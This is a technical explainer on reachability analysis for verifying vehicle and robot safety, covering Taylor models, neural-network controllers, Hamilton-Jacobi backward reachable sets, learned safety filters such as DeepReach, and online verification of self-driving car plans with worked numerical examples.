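Most vehicles have nonlinear dynamics. Air drag, for example, grows with the square of the speed. No single matrix moves every state of a nonlinear system forward in time, and even a convex starting set can bend into a curved shape that no zonotope fits closely.

One remedy is to replace the system with a linear one and treat the difference as an extra disturbance. Near 20 m/s, the term v² is close to 40v − 400, and the difference is (v − 20)². This is at most 1 if the speed stays between 19 and 21 m/s, but can reach 100 if the speed ranges from 10 to 30 m/s. The result is still an over-approximation if the tool includes the whole difference, but the error grows with the size of the set.

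The tool can split a large set into smaller ones and linearise each separately. This soon requires a lot of computation, since halving the range of each of ten variables produces 1,024 smaller sets. Althoff and colleagues list large starting sets for nonlinear systems among the field's open problems.

A Taylor model can keep some of a function's curvature. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a polynomial p and an interval I such that the function's value lies within p(x) + I for every x in a given range. For example, if the speed v is 20 + α, with α between −1 and 1, then v² = 400 + 40α + α². A first-degree Taylor model of v² is the polynomial 400 + 40α with the interval [0, 1], which contains α². A second-degree model is exact because its polynomial can include the α² term.

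The polynomials refer back to the starting state, which prevents some errors that interval arithmetic makes. If we know only that a speed lies between 19 and 21 m/s, subtracting the speed from itself gives a range from −2 to 2. With Taylor models, (20 + α) − (20 + α) is zero, as it should be. The intervals can still grow quickly. The product of two Taylor models (p₁, I₁) and (p₂, I₂) has the interval

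range(p₁)·I₂ + range(p₂)·I₁ + I₁·I₂.

If the speed is 20 + α with an interval of ±0.1, its square has an interval of ±4.21. A long calculation contains many such products.

To follow a differential equation over one step, a tool first builds a polynomial in time and the starting state by repeated approximate integration. It then tries an interval that might be large enough to cover the error, and integrates again with that interval included. If the new interval lies inside the one it tried, this proves that the Taylor model, which is the polynomial plus the interval, contains every true trajectory. Otherwise the tool tries a larger interval.

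Unlike ordinary zonotopes, polynomial zonotopes allow products and powers of the coefficients αᵢ. With a single coefficient α, the points (α, α²) form a piece of a parabola, which an ordinary zonotope would need at least a parallelogram to enclose. *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (Zhang, Niazi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with added constraints for systems with unknown equations. From measurements and a bound on the noise, the method computes the set of all models that could have produced those measurements, then propagates the states through all these models at once. New measurements can rule out some models and shrink the reachable set. The guarantee depends on the noise bound being correct.

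Monotone systems, in which a higher starting state always leads to a higher state later, don't need these methods. The car in the worked example is monotone because starting further ahead, starting faster or accelerating harder never puts it further back or makes it slower later. Two simulations, one with all the lowest values and one with all the highest, therefore give the exact ranges of 18 to 22 m and 18 to 22 m/s. Chen and Sankaranarayanan give traffic networks as another natural example.

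### Switching between modes

In a hybrid automaton, the tool must also find which computed states satisfy the guard of a jump. Suppose a car at 20 m/s starts between 80 and 100 m from an obstacle and begins to react at 50 m. It could reach the 50 m mark anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 seconds after the start. With steps of 0.1 seconds, about ten of the computed sets overlap the guard.

Each overlap is a possible starting set for the next mode. If ten sets overlap every guard, three jumps produce 1,000 sequences to compute. Tools therefore use clustering, which encloses all the overlaps in one larger set. This keeps the number of sequences down, but the larger set includes states the system cannot reach, and the error can grow quickly from one jump to the next. Some tools choose the clusters so that the added error stays below a limit.

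The overlaps also cause errors. If a guard cuts off part of a zonotope, the remaining piece is generally not a zonotope, so the tool has to enclose it in one. Smaller time steps do not remove this error. Polytopes are easy to cut this way, but adding them takes a lot of computation. Chen and Sankaranarayanan note that no known representation handles all the required operations efficiently.

### Neural networks as controllers

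Engineers increasingly train neural networks to control vehicles and robots. Such a controller typically reads the state at fixed intervals, for example ten times a second, and holds its output constant until the next reading. Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe a method for checking these systems that repeats two steps. The first step computes a range that contains the network's output for every state in the current set. The second propagates the set until the next reading, allowing any control value in that range.

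But the two-step loop doesn't track which control value belongs to which state. Suppose a controller sets the acceleration to 20 − v and holds it for one second. A car at 21 m/s slows by 1 m/s and a car at 19 m/s speeds up by 1 m/s, so both end at exactly 20 m/s, as does every car that starts between those speeds. The loop finds speeds of 19 to 21 m/s and accelerations of −1 to 1 m/s², and combines them into speeds of 18 to 22 m/s, a range twice as wide as the one it started with.

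Newer tools keep the connection between a neural network's input and output. CROWN, a method for analysing neural networks, computes lower and upper bounds on the output that are linear functions of the input. In the example, both bounds would be 20 − v, and adding v gives exactly 20. Several tools combine CROWN with Taylor models. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, 2026) does this using Taylor models with a fixed format, so that a graphics processor can handle many sets at once.

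Long horizons are still difficult. Shen and Chou tested a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) with a neural controller on runs up to five times longer than in their main tests. The computed set grew to infinite size in 42% of the runs. Splitting the starting set reduced this to 24%. In the remaining runs at the longest horizon, the median volume with splitting was still about six times that of a set estimated from simulations, compared with almost 19 times without splitting.

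When a check fails, it may also be unclear which action to change. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out that the action to correct may come many steps before the collision, because a car can already be going too fast to stop. Their method applies to controllers that divide the states into cells and assign one action to each cell. When the reachable set touches an unsafe state, the method looks for a different action that keeps the car safe, and if there is none, it goes back a step and tries again. If it gets back to the starting states without success, the result is "unknown", because the problem may be the over-approximation rather than the controller. They used the method to repair controllers for adaptive cruise control and two other tasks.

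Other controllers have no fixed formula and solve an optimisation problem each time they act. Le and colleagues analyse controllers that do this by gradient descent, which improves a plan in small steps. They treat these steps as part of the system's dynamics, so the state includes the plan as well as the vehicle. For a cart that balances a pole, the formula for one of these steps has 31,158 nonlinear terms in its numerator. They still verified that the cart and a simplified drone end up close to their targets from a range of starting states.

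### How far the tools scale

The number of variables a tool can handle depends mostly on the type of system. In 2022, Chen and Sankaranarayanan gave these figures for set propagation:

| Type of system | Number of variables |
|---|---|
| Linear, one mode | more than a billion |
| Linear, with switching | hundreds |
| Nonlinear | tens |

The first figure applies only when each variable depends on few others and the starting and unsafe sets involve only a few variables, so that the tool never has to compute the full set. For linear systems in general, Althoff and colleagues say that the standard methods are usually not enough beyond about 1,000 variables. Nonlinear systems can be an exception in the other direction, since one with hundreds of variables can still be analysed if it splits into parts that barely affect one another.

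Recent work on linear systems has mainly brought more speed. The algorithm by Bjørn and colleagues takes the longest time step that still proves safety. If a set overlaps the unsafe region, the algorithm goes back one step and halves the step length, and after several successful steps it doubles it again. They compared it with two established methods that use a fixed step, on models of real applications:

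| Model | Variables | Bjørn and colleagues | Support functions, fixed step | Decomposition, fixed step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 48 | 0.009 s | 0.25 s | 0.15 s |
| Heat | 200 | 0.18 s | 9.0 s | 4.7 s |
| ISS | 270 | 0.33 s | 2.9 s | not proved after 88.5 s |
| Beam | 384 | 4.4 s | 778 s | 343 s |
| MNA1 | 578 | 2.6 s | 688 s | 123 s |

For the heat model, the new algorithm needed 28 steps, while the decomposition method needed 20,000. The new algorithm takes fewer steps because it computes only as precisely as needed to check one requirement. If an engineer changes the requirement, the calculation has to start again.

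Recent results for nonlinear systems still involve tens of variables, but the computing times are now short. Shen and Chou analysed six quadrotors that pull on one another as if joined by springs, with 72 variables in total. Computing the set for two seconds of flight took 0.2 seconds on a graphics processor. In the position variables, the computed set was on average 1.37 times as wide as the range found in 100,000 simulations. The true set is at least as wide as the simulated range, so the computed set overestimates its width by at most this factor on average. The gap between computed and simulated ranges was larger for a robot arm with ten joints. The computed range for the hand's sideways position was 1.75 times as wide as the simulated one, and splitting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced this to 1.53.

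Developers compare their tools each year on shared problems in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition that does not rank them. For linear dynamics, the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) and the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) both list eight benchmarks and the same two tools, CORA and JuliaReach. For nonlinear dynamics, the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) lists five tools and seven benchmarks, and the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre Dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) lists six tools and seven benchmarks. Only two of the seven nonlinear benchmarks in 2026 involved switching, although real vehicles combine nonlinear dynamics and switching. A separate category covers systems whose variables change at constant rates in each mode, and its *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) lists four tools and eleven benchmarks.

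The competition's category for neural-network controllers is the closest to the problems that arise in vehicles. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes 12 benchmarks and four tools. In one benchmark, a car is travelling at about 30 m/s, 79 to 100 m behind another, when the car in front suddenly brakes. A network with five layers of 20 neurons each controls the rear car's acceleration. The tool must prove that for the next five seconds the gap stays above a minimum of 10 m plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 seconds. This minimum is about 52 m at the start. Another benchmark uses nine small networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. A near collision occurs if two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

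These networks are tiny by current standards. Sasaki and colleagues say that very large networks still cannot be checked, and that checking a network is NP-complete even without modeling the vehicle it controls. The tools also do not all solve quite the same problem. immrax treats the controller as reacting continuously, while the benchmarks specify a controller that acts at fixed intervals.

Results from outside the competition show how much tools can differ on the same system. *Verse* (2026) presents a tool for scenarios with several vehicles and compares it with CORA and JuliaReach on six ARCH benchmarks. Verse solved all six, and was faster and more precise than the other two on several of the nonlinear ones. When Shen and Chou ran immrax on a model of a quadrotor, it returned sets of infinite size in up to 95% of cases. In both comparisons, the developers of one tool also ran its competitors,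 which matters because results depend heavily on settings. Chen and Sankaranarayanan report that different settings of their own tool, Flow*, lead to vastly different computing times and errors. A proof also depends on the tool's arithmetic, and *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) deals with checking it.

### Estimating the set from samples

Another approach is to simulate many runs and draw a set around the states where they end. This needs only a simulator, works with any kind of controller, and is easy to parallelize. It can also give a statistical guarantee, such as 95% confidence that a new run has at most a 1% chance of ending outside the estimated set.

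Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* why such a guarantee may not be enough for safety. The part of the reachable set that the estimate misses may have a low probability but be far from everything the estimate contains. If one run in 1,000 ends in the oncoming lane, an estimate that leaves out that lane can still meet the 1% limit.

Liu and colleagues therefore ask for more: every state in the reachable set must lie within a distance r of the estimated set, and the other way round. They study systems without outside disturbances and assume that the starting set has no very thin parts, that samples can come from anywhere in it, and that nearby trajectories separate at a limited rate L. Up to logarithmic factors and constants, the number of samples needed for n variables and a horizon T is then

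(R·e^(LT)/r)ⁿ,

where R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set. They also prove that no method of drawing a set around independent samples can do better in the worst case. Their lower bound gives a sense of scale. If r is a tenth of R, trajectories separate by a factor of up to e (about 2.7) over the horizon, and the method may fail 5% of the time, the hardest systems with two variables require at least 210 samples. With six variables they require 7 million, and with twelve, as in the model of a single quadrotor, 46 trillion.

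The bound concerns the hardest systems, and many real ones will need fewer samples. It also does not cover methods that choose each new sample based on earlier results. Liu and colleagues tested one such method on simulated robot arms. From the rates they measured, halving the error for a two-joint arm takes about 12 times as many random samples, or 7 times as many chosen ones. For a four-joint arm, it takes about 65 times as many random samples, or 23 times as many chosen ones. Choosing samples well helps, but the number of samples needed still rises steeply as joints are added.

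Set propagation can handle a linear system with 578 variables because it uses the equations, whereas these estimates use only the states where runs end. Some methods combine equations with simulations. If the equations show that trajectories starting within 0.1 m of each other stay within 0.3 m for two seconds, then one simulation accounts for every start within 0.1 m of its own. Once the simulations account for the whole starting set, they amount to a proof. If the 0.3 m is estimated from data, as in the tool GoTube, the result is only statistical. In either case, the number of simulations can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Covering ten variables with ten values each would take ten billion simulations.

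## From which states can a collision no longer be avoided?

The methods so far run forward from the starting states. A backward analysis instead finds the states in which it is already too late to prevent a collision. A car heading straight for a wall at speed v, with maximum braking of 8 m/s², needs a distance of v²/(2·8) to stop, so it cannot avoid the wall if it is any closer than that. This distance is 6.25 m at 10 m/s, 25 m at 20 m/s and 56.25 m at 30 m/s.

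A car 24 m from the wall at 20 m/s would still hit it at 4 m/s under full braking. As Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) explain in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, a 2021 amendment to German law requires highly automated cars to have an accident prevention system and sets priorities for cases of unavoidable damage. The software therefore has to tell avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones. If it declares a collision unavoidable too early, the car may start preparing for impact when it could still have stopped, while declaring it too late leaves less time to prepare.

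### A game against the worst case

The formula assumes that the brakes always deliver 8 m/s². Suppose that a wet road could take away up to 2 m/s² at any moment. In the worst case, the car then needs 33.3 m to stop from 20 m/s. If the wall is 30 m away, the outcome depends on the road. The backward reachable set includes this state, because it contains every state from which the worst disturbance leads to a collision whatever the controller does. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, define it in this way:

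A collision can no longer be avoided from the states in the set B, which contains every state x such that, for every control u(·), there is a disturbance w(·) that makes the trajectory from x enter the unsafe set at some time between 0 and T.

Reachability analysis treats this question as a game between a controller, which steers away from the unsafe set, and a disturbance, which pushes the system towards it. The disturbance has a small advantage because at each instant it can respond to the control being applied, though not to later ones. Real disturbances such as wind don't respond to the controller, but Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, justify the advantage by pointing out that, among all possible disturbances, one will happen to be the worst for the chosen control.

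The second player can also be another driver. Suppose a car at 30 m/s is following one at 20 m/s, and both can brake at 8 m/s². In the worst case, the driver in front immediately brakes fully and stops after 25 m, while the car behind needs 56.25 m to stop. At these speeds, any state with a gap below 31.25 m is therefore in the backward reachable set.

Because B covers a whole time interval, many authors call it a backward reachable tube. The tube can be larger than all the single-time sets put together. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s is 10 m from a thin barrier, in a model that lets the car pass through it. The car reaches the barrier after 0.50 seconds if it coasts and after 0.56 seconds if it brakes fully. The controller can keep the car from being at the barrier at any one chosen moment, but the car will still reach it at some other moment.

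### The value function

To compute the set, we first need a function l(s) that is positive when state s is safe and zero or negative when it is unsafe. The usual choice is the distance to the unsafe set, counted as negative inside it. For the wall, l is the distance d.

The value V(s) is the smallest l during the run when the controller maximises this number and the disturbance minimises it. With reliable brakes, the best control is full braking, so V = d − v²/16. A car at 20 m/s needs 25 m to stop, so its value is 3 m if the wall is 28 m away and −1 m if the wall is 24 m away.

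Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, who also apply the method to failures that a network has learned to recognise in images, give the rule for a system that moves in discrete steps:

V(s) = min( l(s), max over actions of V(next state) ).

The maximum is over actions, so it gives the value of the best next state the car can reach. The outer minimum compares that future with the present, so a car touching the wall now has a value of zero or less even if it would later be clear of the wall. If there is a disturbance, the equation first takes the minimum over disturbances for each action, then the maximum over actions.

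V appears on both sides of this equation, so a program solves it by repetition. It starts with V = l, which only recognises collisions that have already happened. Each pass then looks one step further ahead. With steps of one second, the two cars get these values:

| Time looked ahead | Wall at 28 m | Wall at 24 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 28 m | 24 m |
| 1 s | 12 m | 8 m |
| 2 s | 4 m | 0 m |
| 3 s or more | 3 m | −1 m |

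The values stop changing once the car has had time to come to rest. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that this happens for many systems of interest, and the result then holds for an unlimited time horizon.

The sign of V shows whether a collision can still be avoided from a given state. If V(s) is positive, some way of controlling the system keeps l positive even against the worst disturbance. If V(s) is zero or negative, the disturbance can bring l down to zero however the system is controlled. Some authors count a value of exactly zero as safe. Using V turns a yes-or-no question about collisions into the calculation of a distance, which is much easier for a computer to approximate because it varies smoothly from state to state instead of switching suddenly from yes to no.

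### The Hamilton-Jacobi equation

In continuous time, the corresponding rule is a partial differential equation. Bansal and Tomlin write it, up to notation, as

min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x) and

H = max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w).

Here f gives the rate at which each state variable changes, and the gradient ∇V gives how a small change in each variable affects V. Their product is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. The Hamiltonian, H, is the value of this rate when the control u makes it as high as possible and the disturbance w makes it as low as possible. The term ∂V/∂t accounts for the time left, since the disturbance has more opportunities to lower V over a longer horizon.

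The term l − V must never be negative, so the worst moment of a run is at least as bad as the present one. Without this constraint, a controller that drove through the unsafe set and out the other side before time T would count as having avoided it. The condition V(x, T) = l(x) sets the value to the current distance when no time is left. A solver starts from this condition and works backwards in time.

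The formula for the car satisfies this equation. The gradient of V = d − v²/16 is 1 for distance and −v/8 for speed. If the car brakes at a rate a, the distance changes at −v and the speed at −a, so V changes at −v + av/8. At 20 m/s, coasting lowers V by 20 m per second, and braking at 4 m/s² lowers it by 10 m per second. Full braking leaves V unchanged, so H is zero, as the equation requires once V no longer depends on time.

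For games with two players, the equation is also named after Rufus Isaacs, who used such calculations to find the regions in which a pursuer can catch an evader. In many games V has kinks where its gradient does not exist, for instance where swerving left and swerving right are equally good. Mathematicians then use a generalised solution called a viscosity solution. In *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) proved that the viscosity solution of an equation of this kind gives exactly the backward reachable set.

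### Two aircraft

Their test case is a game between two aircraft that fly at fixed speeds and can only turn. The pursuer wins if it gets within a distance β of the evader. Each aircraft has two position coordinates and a heading, which makes six variables, but the outcome only depends on where the aircraft are relative to each other. Mitchell and colleagues therefore place the evader at the origin, facing along the x₁ axis. The state consists of the pursuer's position (x₁, x₂) and its relative heading x₃:

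ẋ₁ = −vₑ + vₚ cos x₃ + ωₑx₂

ẋ₂ = vₚ sin x₃ − ωₑx₁

ẋ₃ = ωₚ − ωₑ

The evader flies at speed vₑ and the pursuer at speed vₚ. The evader's turn rate ωₑ is the control, and the pursuer's turn rate ωₚ is the disturbance. If the aircraft face each other at equal speed and neither turns, x₃ is 180 degrees and the gap closes at twice that speed. When the evader turns, everything around it appears, from its own viewpoint, to rotate the other way, which is why ωₑ appears in all three equations.

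The unsafe set contains every state with √(x₁² + x₂²) ≤ β. The heading doesn't matter for a collision, so this set is a cylinder. The turn rates only multiply other terms, so each aircraft's best choice is nearly always to turn as hard as it can, and the gradient of V determines the direction. If both can turn at up to ω̄ and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the components of the gradient, the Hamiltonian is

H = p₁(−vₑ + vₚ cos x₃) + p₂vₚ sin x₃ + ω̄|p₁x₂ − p₂x₁ − p₃| − ω̄|p₃|.

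The first two terms describe flying straight. The third is the evader's gain from turning, and the last is the loss the pursuer causes.

With β set to the five miles that US air traffic rules required, the backward reachable set extends many miles in front of the evader but hardly at all behind it. For two identical aircraft, points on the exact boundary can be calculated using game theory. Mitchell and colleagues compared their solution with about 240,000 of these points and found an average error below 3% of a grid cell's width. In about 1,600 cases from real air traffic, the method detected all potential conflicts and raised three false alarms.

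The numerical error is small, but it can go in either direction. The solver is designed for accuracy and does not guarantee an over-approximation, so a collision could still be unavoidable from a state just outside the computed set. A proof of safety requires a bound on this error or an extra margin around the set.

### Acting only at the boundary

The value function also gives a control that keeps the system safe. Outside the backward reachable set, the system can apply any control, provided that at the boundary it switches to the one that maximises H. A safety filter uses this to protect a system whose normal controller has no safety guarantee. Wang and colleagues describe such a filter as a monitor that checks whether a proposed action is safe, a fallback controller, and a rule for overriding the action. Here V serves as the monitor and its gradient supplies the fallback.

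A filter for the car would do nothing at 26 m from the wall and brake fully at 25 m. In practice it must act slightly earlier. If the computer updates the controls every 0.1 seconds, V falls by 2 m between updates for a car coasting at 20 m/s, so the filter has to check whether V will still be positive after the proposed action. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) similarly defines the least restrictive filter as one that intervenes only if no safe trajectory would remain after that action. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that the filter must switch early enough to allow for delays in sensing and switching. A half-second delay would move the car's boundary from 25 to 35 m.

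Errors in the measured state also matter. The standard game assumes a controller that knows the true state, as Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) point out in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They instead analyse a fixed controller and treat errors in its perception as a second opponent.

Switching at the boundary leaves the normal controller as much freedom as possible, but it can make the driving rough. If the normal controller keeps driving toward the wall, the filter may switch on and off rapidly, which engineers call chatter. A control barrier function avoids this by limiting how fast the system may approach the boundary. For example, it could allow V to fall each second by at most its current amount. At 20 m/s and 45 m from the wall, V is 20 m and the car may still coast. At 35 m, V is 10 m and the car must brake at 4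 m/s² or harder. At 25 m, it must brake fully. The filter picks the permitted action closest to the one proposed, so braking builds up gradually, but it starts 20 m earlier than with switching at the boundary. When a person is driving, each correction also takes away some of their control. *Safety with Agency* (2025) presents a filter for assisted motorsport that changes the driver's actions as little as possible.

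### What caution costs

A filter reacts to the worst case even when it is very unlikely. In the example with two cars at 30 and 20 m/s, the filter brakes at a gap of 31.25 m in case the driver in front brakes fully. If that driver stays at 20 m/s, a gap of 6.25 m is enough. The filter therefore keeps the car from using gaps between 6.25 and 31.25 m, although most of the time they would not have led to a collision.

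Mitchell and colleagues call the worst-case treatment "potentially pessimistic", especially for quantities that barely change. The game lets the disturbance jump from one extreme to the other at any moment. This may be reasonable for a gust of wind, but if the uncertain quantity is the weight of a loaded truck, the analysis guards against changes in that weight during the manoeuvre.

One remedy is to start with wide bounds on the disturbance and narrow them as data come in. Bansal and colleagues describe a filter that does this and also intervenes when new measurements cast doubt on its bounds. In experiments, a quadrotor using this filter learned to fly by trial and error without crashing, and retreated when the experimenters introduced a strong disturbance. The narrower bounds let the learning controller act more freely, but they make the guarantee partly statistical.

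### Too many grid cells

A program usually stores V on a grid with one axis per state variable. With 100 points per axis and four bytes per point, three variables need a million points, or 4 megabytes, and six need a trillion points, or 4 terabytes. Each further variable multiplies the total by 100. This exponential growth is known as the curse of dimensionality.

The number of variables limits which problems can be solved, which is why relative coordinates mattered so much for the two aircraft. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could solve problems with up to three variables interactively, while four or five were slow but feasible. According to Bansal and Tomlin, five was still the practical limit in 2020, and attempts at seven used such coarse grids that errors built up quickly.

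Decomposition splits a system into smaller ones. If six variables separate into two groups of three, the grid needs two million cells instead of a trillion. Bansal and colleagues report exact results from decomposing quadrotor models with six and ten variables, where the parts may share some variables. If the parts influence each other too strongly, the analysis can treat a variable from one part as a disturbance in the other. This enlarges the computed set, which still includes every state from which a collision can no longer be avoided.

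Splitting a three-vehicle game into pairs and combining the results can also miss dangers. Bansal and Tomlin found states that are safe for every pair but not for all three vehicles, because the pursuer can force the two evaders to collide with each other as they try to escape.

### Neural approximations

DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that estimates V from a state and a time. Training doesn't require precomputed values of V. At thousands of random points, the program measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the Hamilton-Jacobi equation and adjusts the network to reduce the mismatch. Training begins at the final time, where V equals l, and gradually moves to earlier times.

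Training took 16 hours for the two aircraft in relative coordinates, and the resulting set had a volume error of 0.43%. The same game with all six variables took 17 hours and produced a set that was about as accurate. A three-vehicle game with nine variables took 20 hours, and a problem with ten variables, in which two cars pass a stranded vehicle, took 25 hours. Bansal and Tomlin suspect that the value functions of many common robots have a simpler structure than one would expect from the number of variables, but they do not claim to have overcome the curse of dimensionality in general.

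Later versions of DeepReach build the condition V = l at the final time into the network, or guide the training with trajectories from model predictive control, which plans a short way ahead and replans at every step. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) lists several of these versions, including one for games with an opponent. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) still finds that DeepReach uses data inefficiently and performs poorly on high-dimensional systems with complex dynamics.

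A network's errors are dangerous when they make V too high, because the filter then treats a state as safe when a collision can no longer be avoided. *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) shows that, under some technical conditions, the estimate approaches the true V everywhere as the training error goes to zero. In practice the training error never reaches zero. DeepReach also penalises positive and negative errors equally, so it has no tendency to underestimate V, which would be safer.

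*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) changes the training so that the estimate tends to fall slightly below the true value. A second term in the training objective keeps the network from classifying every state as unsafe, which it did without that term. In the six-variable aircraft game, DeepReach classified 1.2% of the unsafe states as safe, and ConDR 0.06%. However, ConDR classified more of the safe states as unsafe, 0.7% compared with 0.3% for DeepReach.

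They then used the networks as safety filters and counted collisions:

| Test | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, 3 variables, safe starts | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Two aircraft, 6 variables, safe starts | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Three vehicles, 9 variables, unchecked starts | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor, 13 variables, unchecked starts | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

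In the last two rows, a collision may already have been unavoidable from some starting states. In the first two, every starting state was safe according to a grid solution, so an exact filter should have prevented all the collisions. With ConDR, 7.8% of the six-variable runs still ended in a collision, although it misclassified very few states. One likely reason is that a filter of this type lets the system go right up to the boundary, where even a small error in V can cause a collision.

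A check after training can make up for some of these errors. Givens and colleagues prove that if the network violates the equation by at most δ at every point, and V never exceeds l, then the true backward reachable set lies within the states where the estimate is at most δT. A filter could use this larger set instead. But they estimate δ from 200,000 random points, which establishes with 99.9% confidence that the bound holds on 99% of the domain. This statistical check has the same weakness as reachable sets estimated from samples. A formal check would have to bound the violation everywhere. The larger set can also fill much of the state space. For the nine-variable problem, it filled 25% with ConDR and 38% with DeepReach.

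### Backward sets without a grid

For linear systems, zonotopes and polytopes can replace the grid in a backward analysis as well. Wetzlinger and Althoff (2025), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*, compute the states that cannot avoid being in the unsafe set X after exactly t seconds as

e^(−At)((X ⊕ −Z_W) ⊖ Z_U).

Z_W contains every shift the disturbance can cause in that time, and Z_U contains every shift the control can cause. The Minkowski sum enlarges the unsafe set by the effect of the disturbance. The Minkowski difference ⊖ then shrinks it by the effect of the control, keeping only the points that stay inside the enlarged set under every shift in Z_U. The matrix moves the result back in time.

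Suppose a drone is above a forbidden strip 10 m wide. It can move sideways at up to 2 m/s, while wind can push it sideways at up to 1 m/s. Over one second, allowing for the wind adds 1 m to each side of the strip, making it 12 m wide, and allowing for the drone's own movement then removes 2 m from each side, leaving 8 m. A drone within 4 m of the centre line is therefore not guaranteed to leave the strip within that second.

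The method picks several control histories, each covering the whole time interval, and computes for each one the states from which the disturbance can cause a collision. A state from which a collision can't be avoided must appear in all of these sets, so their intersection contains every such state. Adding more control histories can shrink the intersection but never enlarge it. The controller has to commit to its whole plan before the disturbance responds, which puts it at a greater disadvantage than in the Hamilton-Jacobi game, so the intersection may also include states from which a collision could still be avoided.

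On a pursuit game with four variables, this took 0.11 seconds. A grid solver needed 2.4 seconds with 15 points per axis and 197 seconds with 35. Wetzlinger and Althoff also analysed a line of trucks with three variables each. For a single point in time, they handled 667 trucks, or 2,001 variables, in 84 seconds. For a two-second interval, which collision avoidance requires, they handled 33 trucks, or 99 variables, in 70 seconds, but the analysis of 50 trucks exceeded the 100-second limit.

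These results apply only to linear systems. To find the set of states from which a quadrotor cannot avoid hitting the ground, Wetzlinger and Althoff used a linearised model with six variables and treated the linearisation error as a disturbance. When they assumed a disturbance ten times larger in the horizontal direction, this set grew. A car that steers sharply is far from linear, so the same approach would need large disturbance bounds and would classify many avoidable collisions as unavoidable.

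## How is a car checked while it drives, and what have tests shown?

Three variables are enough to describe the game between two aircraft, but traffic involves many more. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff count 63 variables for a car sharing a five-lane road with ten other road users. Even with only 20 possible values for each variable, this gives about 10⁸² traffic situations, more than the number of atoms in the universe, so engineers cannot check them all before the car goes on sale.

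Online verification takes place while the car is driving. The car's computer checks each new manoeuvre against the traffic around it at that moment, and the car carries out only the manoeuvres that pass.

### Every plan ends in a stop

A planner proposes where the car should be at each moment over the next few seconds. The plan must end with the car at a standstill in a safe place. Otherwise a plan could be free of collisions up to its last second and still leave the car in a state from which it can no longer avoid one. Althoff and Dolan, in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, describe the check in these steps:

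1. Compute the reachable set of the ego vehicle, the car that is running the check, as it follows the plan with sensor noise and disturbances. From this set, derive the car's occupancy, the part of the road it could cover during each short time interval.
2. Compute the occupancy of every other road user for the same intervals.
3. Accept the plan if the ego vehicle stays on the road and its occupancy never overlaps another one in the same interval.
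4. Otherwise, keep following the last plan that passed, including the stop at its end.

For example, a car is driving at 20 m/s towards a queue of stationary cars. It can brake at 6 to 8 m/s², so it needs at most 33.3 m to stop. In each plan, the car drives at 20 m/s for another half second, covering 10 m, and then brakes.

| Distance to the queue at the start of the plan | Distance the plan may need | Result |
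|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 43.3 m | accepted |
| 50 m | 43.3 m | accepted |
| 40 m | 43.3 m | rejected |

The computer checks each plan while the car is driving the first half second of the previous one. When the third plan fails the check, the car starts the braking contained in the second plan and stops at least 6.7 m short of the queue.

In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff prove by induction that this is enough to keep the car safe. The car begins at a standstill, which is safe. In each later cycle, it either gets a newly accepted plan or keeps the old one. The old plan remains safe even if another driver does something unexpected, because the earlier check covered everything that driver was allowed to do.

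The check applies to the plan, not the software that produced it. A carmaker could therefore update the planner, or replace it with a neural network, without verifying the planner itself. Pek, Koschi and Althoff put the check between the planner and the controller that steers and brakes. They also store the last accepted plan in a separate memory, so the car can still come to a safe stop if the computer that runs the checks fails.

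### Where could everyone be?

The occupancy of the ego vehicle depends on its size, position and heading. A car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide takes up 2.03 m of the road's width if its heading is off by 3 degrees. If its sideways position is also uncertain by 0.3 m in each direction, the occupancy is 2.63 m wide. Althoff and Dolan point out that a car can stray from its planned path by more than a metre in an emergency manoeuvre. A fixed safety margin wide enough to cover this would be simpler, but it would stop the car from creeping through a narrow gap between parked vehicles.

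The ego vehicle doesn't know what other road users are planning, so their predicted occupancy has to cover everywhere they might go. If a car's acceleration is at most a in any direction, after t seconds the car is within at²/2 of the point it would have reached at constant velocity. For a limit of 8 m/s², this distance is 4 m after one second, 16 m after two and 100 m after five, so the predicted occupancy would soon cover the whole road.

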